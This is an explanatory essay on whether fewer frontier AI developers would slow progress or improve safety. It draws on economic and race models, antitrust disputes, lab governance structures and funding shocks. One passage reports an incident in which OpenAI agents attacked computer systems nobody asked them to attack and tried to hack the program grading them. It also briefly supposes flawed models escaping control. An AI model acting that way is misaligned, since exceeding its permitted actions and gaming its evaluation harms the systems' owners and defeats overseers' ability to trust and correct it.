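In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) asked what would have happened if Intel had never had a serious rival. Intel and AMD sold about 95% of the processors in personal computers. The economists built a model in which both companies chose prices and research spending every three months, while customers decided whether to upgrade or wait. They fitted it to prices, market shares and rates of improvement from 1993 to 2004, and then removed AMD from the model.

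Without AMD, processors would have improved 4.2% faster. After ten years, Intel would have been about five months ahead of where the two companies got by competing. It would have spent about twice as much on research as the two companies combined, so the extra money would have produced little extra progress. Prices would have been 50% higher, and customers would have been worse off by about $12 billion a year, even after allowing for the better processors.

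In the model, Intel kept innovating without AMD because processors last for years, so it still had to compete with the ones it had already sold. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases replaced an older machine. Two companies innovated faster than one if enough first-time buyers arrived, or if customers cared a lot about quality and little about price. Two equal companies also innovated up to 11% faster than a monopoly when copying was moderately easy, but more slowly when it was very easy or impossible.

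AI customers usually rent access to a model, so a lab with no rivals could withdraw its old models instead of competing with them. AI sales are also growing very fast. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in one quarter, though some of that may have come from existing customers. Both differences make an AI monopoly less likely to innovate faster, as Intel did in the economic model. If copying were very easy, faster innovation under a monopoly would be more likely.

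### From a dozen hard-disk makers to three

About a dozen companies made hard disks in 1996, and three were left in 2016. In *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, Igami and Uetake (2020) modelled how these companies chose between carrying on as before, improving their technology, buying a rival and leaving the industry. They estimated the cost of each choice from what the companies had done, then simulated the industry under different merger rules. The table uses results they presented in 2019.

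| Fewest companies that mergers could leave | Innovations in the simulation | Difference from the three-company rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5 | -6.8% |
| 2 | 47.8 | -1.9% |
| 3 | 48.8 | – |
| 4 | 49.4 | +1.3% |
| 6 | 50.5 | +3.5% |

These totals cover the whole simulated period, when the industry averaged about six companies under every rule. The effect was therefore probably larger than the table shows in the years when only one or two companies were left.

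Companies had much more reason to innovate when there were three than when there was one, but adding more made less difference. A company without rivals mostly replaces its own products when it improves them, whereas a company with rivals may lose customers if a rival improves first. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), which reviews an earlier study by Igami, reluctance to replace existing products may also help explain why newcomers to the hard-disk industry were more likely to innovate than established companies. A hyperscaler that bought a lab could be reluctant for the same reason. Google, for instance, might hesitate to release an assistant that drew users away from its search advertising.

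Igami and Uetake inferred innovation from falling production costs, but AI labs compete mainly by making better products. In *Mergers and innovation* (2021), Bennato, Davies and colleagues used more direct measures to study the mergers that cut the number of hard-disk makers from five to three in 2011 and 2012. Research spending rose and patenting fell, probably because the companies duplicated less work and filed fewer patents meant only to block rivals. Seagate and Toshiba released more new models than they otherwise would have, but Western Digital released fewer. Regulators had made Western Digital run its acquired business separately for years, which may have prevented it from combining the research teams.

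Innovation has fared worse after drug company mergers. Bennato and colleagues cite three studies, the largest covering 165 mergers, and all three found less innovation afterwards on average. Drug research may resemble AI research more closely than hard-disk manufacturing does, because in both fields most ideas fail and it is hard to predict which will work.

### How much pressure would remain?

Google took first place on the Artificial Analysis index in late October 2026 and lost it to Anthropic within a month. Such frequent releases are good evidence of competitive pressure, but weaker evidence that competition speeds up research, because a lab can release the same progress in smaller steps.

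OpenAI had less competition after it released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no rival clearly overtook it for about a year. Progress sped up soon after rivals caught up, as the theory of Aghion and colleagues would predict. But reasoning models seem to have caused much of the speedup, and OpenAI was reportedly working on them while it was still ahead.

If only one or two American developers survived, they would still have Chinese competitors. Moonshot's best open-weight model was only about three months behind the leaders overall, though Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Anyone with enough chips can run these models, so a leader can charge much more than the cost of computing only if it offers something better. A downloaded model, like Intel's old processors, keeps working for as long as its owner wants to use it.

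Progress may still slow despite this competition. If the leaders stopped improving, Moonshot could no longer learn from them once it had caught up, and it would have to find new methods itself, with less compute. An American monopoly could stay ahead by moving only slightly faster than its followers could on their own.

Economic models also assume that companies want only profit, but OpenAI and Anthropic say they also have a mission. Without rivals, a lab that wanted AI to cure diseases might work just as hard, while one worried about the dangers might slow down. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-minded project and start helping it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI defines AGI there as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

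### Three, two or one

The evidence that consolidation would do little to slow progress is strongest for a market with three developers left. In the hard-disk simulations, allowing mergers to leave three companies instead of six reduced innovation by only about 3%, and the three companies that survived in reality spent more on research after their mergers. Memory chips improved slowly once three companies dominated that market, but the slowdown had begun earlier. AI would still lose a lot of variety if only three developers remained, since at least ten were less than a year behind the leader in December 2026.

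Two developers could be enough to sustain progress if they competed hard. Processor performance doubled about every seven quarters while Intel and AMD dominated the market. But two labs can watch each other more easily than ten can, and each might postpone an expensive training run if it expected the other to do the same. If one failed, the other would have a monopoly.

Merging into a single developer would bring the largest gain from pooling compute. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 the five largest American developers together used about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. At growth of 2.5-fold a year, combining them would have been equivalent to about 16 months of growth. If the lack of rivals then slowed growth by 7% on a logarithmic scale, about the size of the drop in the hard-disk simulation, the advantage would last almost 20 years. If it halved growth on the same scale,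 the advantage would be gone in less than three years.

A government project could pool even more. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get?* calculated that spending $244 billion a year for three years could pay for a training run of about 10^29 operations, roughly two years earlier than expected. The four largest technology companies planned to spend about three times that annual amount in 2026, so such a project would now be unusual mainly for using so many of its chips in one run.

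But a single developer might use its chips badly. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that more bureaucracy and fewer new ideas could outweigh the benefit of extra compute. China might also respond by pooling its own developers' compute, or by trying to slow the American project, for example with a blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Forethought could not tell whether American progress would be faster or slower.

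## Would fewer frontier developers make AI safer?

Slower progress would give researchers more time to make AI safe. Consolidation could also make developers more careful, even if progress didn't slow, because a company with fewer rivals has less reason to skip tests to release first. But a few dominant companies could be dangerous in other ways, and labs in financial trouble might take more risks before anyone rescued them.

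### A race between two teams or five

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

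Each team's skill is a random number between zero and a maximum, µ. If µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners. If µ is small, a team can overtake more skilled rivals by taking risks.

Building a successful AI is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. Teams with an enmity of 0 don't care who wins, while teams with an enmity of 1 think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

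The model predicts a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows any team's skill, even their own. If a team lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

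s = µ / (e × n)

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Below that limit, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level.

If every team knows every other team's skill, the most skilled team always wins, but its lead over the second-best team limits how careful it can be. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it were any more careful, the second-best team could win by cutting its own precautions. With more teams, the best two are usually closer in skill, so the leader takes more risk.

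The table shows the chance of disaster at an enmity of 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 2 | 5 teams, µ = 2 | 2 teams, µ = 10 | 5 teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Having fewer teams usually lowers the risk. More teams can be safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

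Lowering enmity can reduce risk about as much as having fewer teams. If five teams know everyone's skill and µ is 2, halving enmity cuts the risk from 67% to 45%. With two teams at full enmity, the risk is 42%. Rivals that trusted each other more might therefore get much of the safety benefit of merging while staying separate.

### What if there is more than one winner?

In practice, AI developers don't compete for a single prize, and a lab can lose the lead and stay in business, as Google did when Anthropic overtook it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which teams share the market in proportion to their speed. A lab that can make good profits in second place has less reason to take risks to come first.

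In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use to make its AI more capable. The leader wins a prize, and every surviving lab keeps its income, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all.

| Labs | Compute spent on capabilities | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
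|---|---|---|---|
| 2, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 3, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A lab that slows down removes only its own share of the danger and lowers its chance of winning the prize. With more labs, each controls a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from. A lab with no rivals would choose the same pace as labs under the common rule. That pace might still be too fast for everyone else, because the labs in the model ignore harm to outsiders.

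The percentages are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and adjusted the model so that three labs would spend half their compute on capabilities. When Gan reduced the prize from half of the labs' total value to a quarter and left the rest of the model unchanged, the risk with three labs fell from 75% to 49%.

In Gan's model, each additional lab brings its own compute, but a merger leaves the same chips with fewer owners. Gan cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that is closer to a merger because it divides a fixed pool of resources among developers. In that model, having more developers shifts resources towards speed.

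### What if developers can respond to each other?

The teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, whereas real developers choose repeatedly and can react to their rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge. A disaster would end both firms' profits.

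If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, racing and holding back are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If the danger is high enough, racing forever is no longer stable, because each firm would rather slow down than risk all its future profits. Two selfish firms can therefore restrain themselves without a merger or a formal agreement. Fudenberg and Koh did not test whether three or ten firms could do the same.

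In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues found that teams took more risks when they knew more about each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, secrecy made restraint harder, because a firm could build up a larger lead before its rival noticed. The results differ because the teams in the 2013 model can use information only to judge how much risk they need to take, while firms that move repeatedly can also use it to detect a rival that speeds up. Real labs publish test scores for the models they release but often keep stronger ones private, so a lab could speed up without its rivals noticing.

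### Does safety always cost speed?

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that competition reduces safety. Dario Amodei thinks it can also improve safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), after a few recruits do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing that Anthropic makes its rivals safer, and he concedes that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. But the effect he describes depends on several employers competing for the same people, so consolidation would weaken it.

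Safety research can also encourage labs to go faster. When Gan raised the share of compute spent on safety from 5% to 25% at all three labs, the risk fell from 75% to 54%. It would have fallen further if the labs had not also raised the share they spent on capabilities from 50% to 75%.

### Could fewer developers agree on limits more easily?

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on AI labs to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people and to put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text, as the shared measure (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that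 labs could easily game it.

A small group would find such a deal easier to negotiate and enforce. Three developers form three pairs that have to trust or monitor each other, while ten form 45. Each member of a small group also knows that if it cheats, the others will probably stop complying.

In Gan's model, one lab slowing down alone is no substitute for an agreement. If one of three labs slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would still spend 35% of their compute on capabilities. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if all three followed the rule.

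Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reached a voluntary agreement with the US president on 29 September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by independent board committees. The accord does not limit the speed of development or set penalties, so Gan expects it to make labs somewhat safer without slowing the race.

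American labs would still have Chinese rivals after consolidating, so they might soon lose their lead if a limit applied only to them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race between the United States and China would promote secrecy and make it harder to cooperate on safety research. Even a single American lab could feel pressure from that race, especially if the government expected it to win.

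### The antitrust problem

Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on 12 September 2026 that AI companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. A promise among competitors to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like a cartel, and Amodei acknowledged that some of his proposal would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

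Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They accept that any company may slow down on its own, but say the companies may not "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

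The plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies agreed to something, and an essay and some approving posts are weak evidence of a binding deal. But even a weak case can discourage companies from talking, because US law lets successful antitrust plaintiffs claim three times their losses.

Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that labs did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Each could be right about a different kind of cooperation. Gan notes that the Justice Department weighs the benefits of qualifying joint research and technical standards against the harm, instead of treating them as automatically illegal. Sharing a method for testing models is probably legally safer for labs than agreeing to postpone releases.

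The main objection to a waiver is that it would let the leading companies write rules that suit them. Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), agreed with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A waiver that covered test results and research speed, but not prices or customers, would reduce the risk of self-serving rules but not eliminate it.

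A law that limited every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making an agreement with each other. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking for such a law, and in November Amodei proposed one that included speed limits. But President Trump had rejected calls for regulation in September, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

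A merger would also avoid the problem, if competition authorities allowed it. Three rival labs may not be free to agree to delay their next models, but a company that owned all three could delay its next model for as long as it liked.

### What a smaller field could lose

A company without rivals could also use its freedom to gain power. If one developer controlled the only AI that could do most skilled work, it could decide which businesses and governments had access and on what terms, and customers could not threaten to leave. Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Forethought tentatively opposed a single Western AI project for the same reason.

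With fewer developers, one company's mistake would also reach more people. Suppose three labs each serve a third of all customers, and each has a 10% chance of releasing a model with a serious hidden flaw. If the chances are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one lab releases a flawed model and a 0.1% chance that all three do. If one lab served everyone, it would have a 10% chance of exposing every customer to a flaw. Consolidation would therefore make failures rarer but larger, though the difference would be smaller in practice because labs use similar methods and may make the same mistakes.

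This matters most for harm that is limited to a developer's own customers, such as faulty medical advice or a security hole in software that a model wrote. Other failures could harm everyone, whoever built the model. If any flawed model could escape control and cause a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe would be 27% with three labs and 10% with one. Much of the disagreement about consolidation and safety arises because people differ on which kind of harm they fear more.

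Several labs can also learn from each other's accidents. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei cited this incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and disclosed similar but less serious incidents at Anthropic. A monopolist could also learn from its own accidents, but it would have no competitors that gained by drawing attention to them.

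Researchers who disagree with their employer would have fewer places to go. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI to set up a lab they hoped would push the industry towards safer practices. If a single company owned all the frontier models, a researcher who resigned in protest would lose access to them, so the threat of resignation would be a weaker check on the company. Outside evaluators could replace part of this check. Amodei wants every frontier developer to give groups such as METR the kind of access employees have, so that outsiders can report what the company does.

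### Labs in financial trouble

A financial shock could make labs more reckless before it reduced their number. Suppose a lab will go bankrupt in three months unless a new model brings in customers, but its safety tests will take four months. If it releases the model untested, there is a 40% chance that sales save the company and a 5% chance that the model does $20 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the shareholders have little reason to care about it because they would lose everything in a bankruptcy anyway. Economists call this kind of risk-taking by a nearly bankrupt company "gambling for resurrection."

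The race models support the same conclusion. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, less skilled teams take more risk when each team knows only its own skill. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, a team with a skill of 1.6 chooses a safety level of 0.8, while one with a skill of 0.4 chooses only 0.2. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms were more likely to race if they cared less about future profits, and a lab that may not exist next year has little reason to protect its later profits.

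*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponents' latest choices. However, the players were not running companies, and falling behind in a game differs from running out of money.

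Most of the evidence from companies comes from other industries. The economist Nancy Rose studied US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially small ones. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues, without measuring the effect, that an AI firm unable to raise money for compute risks becoming obsolete and so is under pressure to speed up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only limited evidence on how well developers' voluntary safety measures work over the long term. Developers adopted those measures while money was plentiful, so the measures' record so far is a poor guide to what a nearly bankrupt lab would do.

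Some things would limit the danger. A lab short of money usually has less compute, so the model it rushes out may be weaker than its rivals'. OpenAI is the worrying exception, since in late 2026 it was near the top of the rankings but struggling to raise money. A likely buyer or rescuer would also want to avoid inheriting lawsuits like those Character.AI faced. And a lab that cancelled a large training run to save cash would avoid the risks of creating a more capable model, even if it tested its existing ones less.

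The risks of the transition could outweigh the later benefits for years. Suppose a shock doubles the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 2% for two years, and consolidation then lowers it to 0.75%. The first two years add about two percentage points of risk, and each later year removes a quarter of a point, so it would take about eight more years to make up the difference. Backers could reduce the danger by making emergency loans conditional on finishing safety tests, which would give a struggling lab the time and a financial reason to complete them.

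## What would happen to safety teams and safety-focused labs?

A lab that is running out of money can skip its safety tests and lay off the people who run them, but doing so would not save much. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute in July 2026, according to EconoTimes. If a lab with the same split had to cut research compute by a fifth, ending all its safety work would cover less than a third of the cut.

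### Twitter and Microsoft

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, partly with about $13 billion of loans that the company had to repay. A week later he laid off about half of its roughly 7,500 staff, saying he had no choice because Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. He kept only one member of a team of fewer than 20 that studied whether Twitter's algorithms treated users unfairly. Trust and safety, the department that dealt with abuse and misinformation, lost only about 15% of its staff, according to its head, Yoel Roth. So Twitter at first cut its safety researchers much more deeply than the safety staff it needed to run the site, but within about ten days it also dropped thousands of contractors, many of them content moderators.

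Microsoft had much less need to save money. In January 2023 it announced 10,000 job cuts, less than 5% of its workforce, and blamed the economic downturn and "changing customer priorities", according to IBTimes' *Microsoft Axes AI Ethics And Society Team As Part Of Mass Layoffs* (2023). That March, Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* revealed that the cuts included the whole ethics and society team, which helped designers apply Microsoft's AI principles to its products.

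Microsoft's AI ethics team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020, according to Mackie (2023), *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft*. Microsoft moved most of them to other groups that year, and only about seven were left by the time of the 2023 layoffs. Even at $500,000 each, seven people would have cost $3.5 million a year, while Microsoft was investing billions in OpenAI. Saving money is therefore a less likely reason for the layoffs than the one Mackie gives, that Microsoft's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers faster. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes its internal rules, and said its total investment in responsible AI was growing.

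These teams mostly worked on fairness and product design, so their fate is an imperfect guide to what would happen to researchers who study catastrophic risks.

### Teams that OpenAI closed during a boom

OpenAI closed several safety teams while investors were competing to fund it. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

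OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, the same month it raised $6.6 billion. It disbanded its small Mission Alignment team in February 2026, the month it announced $110 billion of new investment. OpenAI moved many of the staff to other teams, so the closures don't show how much safety work stopped.

Plentiful money did not protect these teams, because a fast-growing lab has other uses for its chips. But the boom helped the researchers who left. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead similar work. If a credit crunch had frozen hiring at other labs, he might have had to choose between staying at OpenAI and losing access to frontier models.

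### What survives a takeover

Google's treatment of DeepMind suggests that safety researchers can do well under a rich owner even if promises of independence go largely unfulfilled. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board but never named its members. DeepMind's leaders later spent years asking for a more independent legal structure. Google ended those talks in 2021 without granting one, the *Wall Street Journal* reported.

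In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, to speed up its work after the launch of ChatGPT. DeepMind's safety team for very advanced AI reported that it nearly doubled in size, growing by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. In May 2024, Google DeepMind published its first framework for testing models for dangerous capabilities. But in February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

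A struggling lab could not count on a buyer treating it so well. Google had plenty of money, already owned both labs and put DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in charge of the combined company.

In an acqui-hire, the researchers come under the buyer's safety rules. Two months after Microsoft hired most of its staff, Inflection signed an international agreement in Seoul to publish a plan for managing severe risks. Inflection was not among the 12 companies that METR listed as having such plans in 2025. It had less need for one because it had stopped trying to build frontier models. Microsoft had published a plan, which covered the models that Inflection's former researchers were now building.

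A buyer can also promise to keep an independent body that protects the company's mission. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

The arrangement caused little public conflict for two decades. In 2021, the directors decided to stop sales of Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the Palestinian territories by not renewing a local company's licence. Several US states sold their Unilever investments in protest. In 2022, Unilever overrode the directors and gave the local company permanent rights to sell the ice cream. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the directors had achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

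The directors sued Unilever twice. In 2025, Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company. The new company set a nine-year term limit for independent directors, which disqualified the chair and two others. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct, leaving only the two directors appointed by the parent company. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

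Fried and Reiter blame the directors for much of the damage, but the case also shows how an owner can wear down an independent body over several years. A company that bought an AI lab might face a much larger conflict, because delaying one frontier model could cost it billions of dollars.

### What protects Anthropic's commitments?

Anthropic has three main legal protections for its mission, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes.

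| Protection | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Directors must balance shareholders' finances, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of AI | The directors decide how to balance them |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors through a special Class T share | It does not manage the company |
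| Founders' Class F share | Gives the seven founders 50.1% of votes on general matters | Founders can use it for or against safety |

Public-benefit status lets directors delay a profitable model because it is dangerous, but it doesn't force them to. Anthropic acknowledged in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that someone harmed by a model could not use this status to make the board act, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors.

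The trust was supposed to make the directors more accountable to the public. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, so they would not lose money if the share price fell. They can choose four of the seven directors, a majority, but one of those four seats was empty in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

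The trustees may also lack the expertise to judge whether a model is safe. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as of late October: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

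Shareholders can also abolish the trust. Under the original design, a large enough majority could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School called this a "kill switch" and thought it made the structure workable, because trustees who feared removal would not push investors too far (Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*). But he said this before Anthropic disclosed the founders' new share. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees agree. Most employees would have a lot of money at stake in that decision.

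### If a buyer or creditors gained the upper hand

Suppose a hyperscaler wanted to buy Anthropic and drop its safety commitments. Even if it bought every Class A share, the kind that trades on the stock market, it would have only 49.9% of the general vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that issuing more shares would not reduce the founders' 50.1%, so an emergency share sale would not weaken their control. The trust would still choose most of the directors. A full merger normally needs approval from both the board and the shareholders, so either the trust's directors or the founders could stop it.

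The founders could lose this power by disagreeing. If a majority of them can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A shares. For example, if 70% of Class A votes favoured a sale, 70% of the Class F votes would count in favour too. The share also disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the group that holds it. The trust would then be the main obstacle to a buyer.

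If the founders and directors approved a merger, the buyer would have to keep the trust only if the deal required it. The trust's directors could demand a promise to keep it, but Unilever's example shows that such promises can be hard to enforce.

A buyer could also hire Anthropic's researchers and license its models. According to loops, the company's September 2026 charter requires Anthropic to notify the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model, which would give the trust's directors a chance to refuse the licence. But the directors could not stop the researchers from leaving, and the threat of a staff exodus forced OpenAI's board to take Altman back in 2023.

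Creditors have no votes while a company is paying its bills. They can still set conditions for lending more or accepting late payment, such as a date by which the lab must release its next model. The directors could refuse if they thought the deadline too risky, but the company might then fail.

In a US bankruptcy, creditors come before shareholders, and a court can approve a plan that cancels all the old shares. That would end the powers of Anthropic's trust and founders, because both depend on holding shares. A buyer that took only the models and data centers would not have to adopt Anthropic's public purpose. Bankruptcy is a distant danger for Anthropic while it has about $250 billion, but its governance rules are secure only while it can pay its debts.

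OpenAI's safety protections are stronger in some ways. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, and its safety committee can stop a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked state attorneys general to change the agreement behind this structure, should the structure make it hard to list its shares at a good price. OpenAI's trouble raising money in late 2026 gives it more reason to ask for that change.

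### How the FTX collapse removed grants

Many safety researchers work at nonprofits and universities that depend on grants. In 2022, one of their largest new funders was the Future Fund, which got its money from Sam Bankman-Fried and other leaders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes.

FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of its promised grants. Some groups had already hired people or made plans based on that money.

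Groups that had already received their grants also risked losing them, because a bankrupt company's creditors can sometimes recover money it recently gave away. The Alignment Research Center, Christiano's nonprofit, said it would return $1.25 million. FTX's new managers later sought records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million it had received.

FTX's collapse did less harm to Anthropic than to small nonprofits, although FTX had been one of Anthropic's largest investors. FTX had bought about $500 million of shares and could not demand its money back. Its bankruptcy managers sold the shares to other investors in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, while Anthropic kept the original investment.

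Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety and the most likely replacement for FTX, offered to consider applications from groups that had lost FTX money. But it also paused most new grants in this area for a time and raised its standards. Its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had also become poorer. They had made much of their fortune from Facebook, and shares in its parent company, Meta, fell 64% in 2022.

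### Would an AI crash cut safety funding again?

Much of the money that could fund future safety research is in AI shares. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic's seven founders own about 240 million shares each and have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares into its Public Benefit Fund. The table shows the value of these shares, in billions of dollars, at different share prices.

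| Source | At the listing price of $83 | After a 50% fall | After a 90% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 112 | 56 | 11 |
| Public Benefit Fund | 70 | 35 | 7 |

The OpenAI Foundation depends on AI shares too. Its 26% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $325 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation the company was seeking in late 2026, if later share sales have not diluted it. Two of the field's long-standing donors, Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic.

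Much of this wealth may go to other causes, such as health, but the amounts are far larger than past safety funding. Philanthropists gave roughly $100 million a year to AI safety in the early 2020s. If Anthropic's fund lost 90% of its value and gave away the rest at that rate, the money could last 70 years.

A crash would be more dangerous for groups that had already expanded. Suppose a research group spends $10 million a year, all from a donor who gives away 2% of a $500 million fortune in AI shares each year. If the shares fell 46%, as Nvidia's did in the autumn of 2026, the yearly gift would drop to $5.4 million. The group would have to find another donor or lay off almost half its staff. It could protect itself by asking for two years of funding in cash, and the donor could help by selling some shares before a crash.

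A fall in share prices would also be less disruptive than the FTX collapse in one way, since nobody could demand that charities return grants they had already received just because the donor had become poorer.

### Could a shock help safety research?

Researchers whose shares had lost value would be cheaper for nonprofits and universities to hire. This would help a funder with plenty of cash, but a funder that held AI shares might lose more than it saved. If its budget fell by 50% and researchers' pay fell by 25%, it could afford a third fewer people.

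Small nonprofits might also struggle to attract researchers even when they could afford to hire them, as small startups did in the Covid downturn. Some safety researchers care enough about the work to accept the risk, but the loss of promised FTX grants shows how insecure these jobs can be.

Commercial pressure might ease if customers wanted less AI. Labs would then have spare chips, and some could go to safety researchers, who struggled to get them at OpenAI during the boom. But a downturn doesn't always make labs slow down. Microsoft cut its ethics and society team in early 2023 while it was rushing to release OpenAI's models. A shock that hit only lenders might leave demand just as strong, so labs would have the same reason to hurry and less money for other work, including safety.

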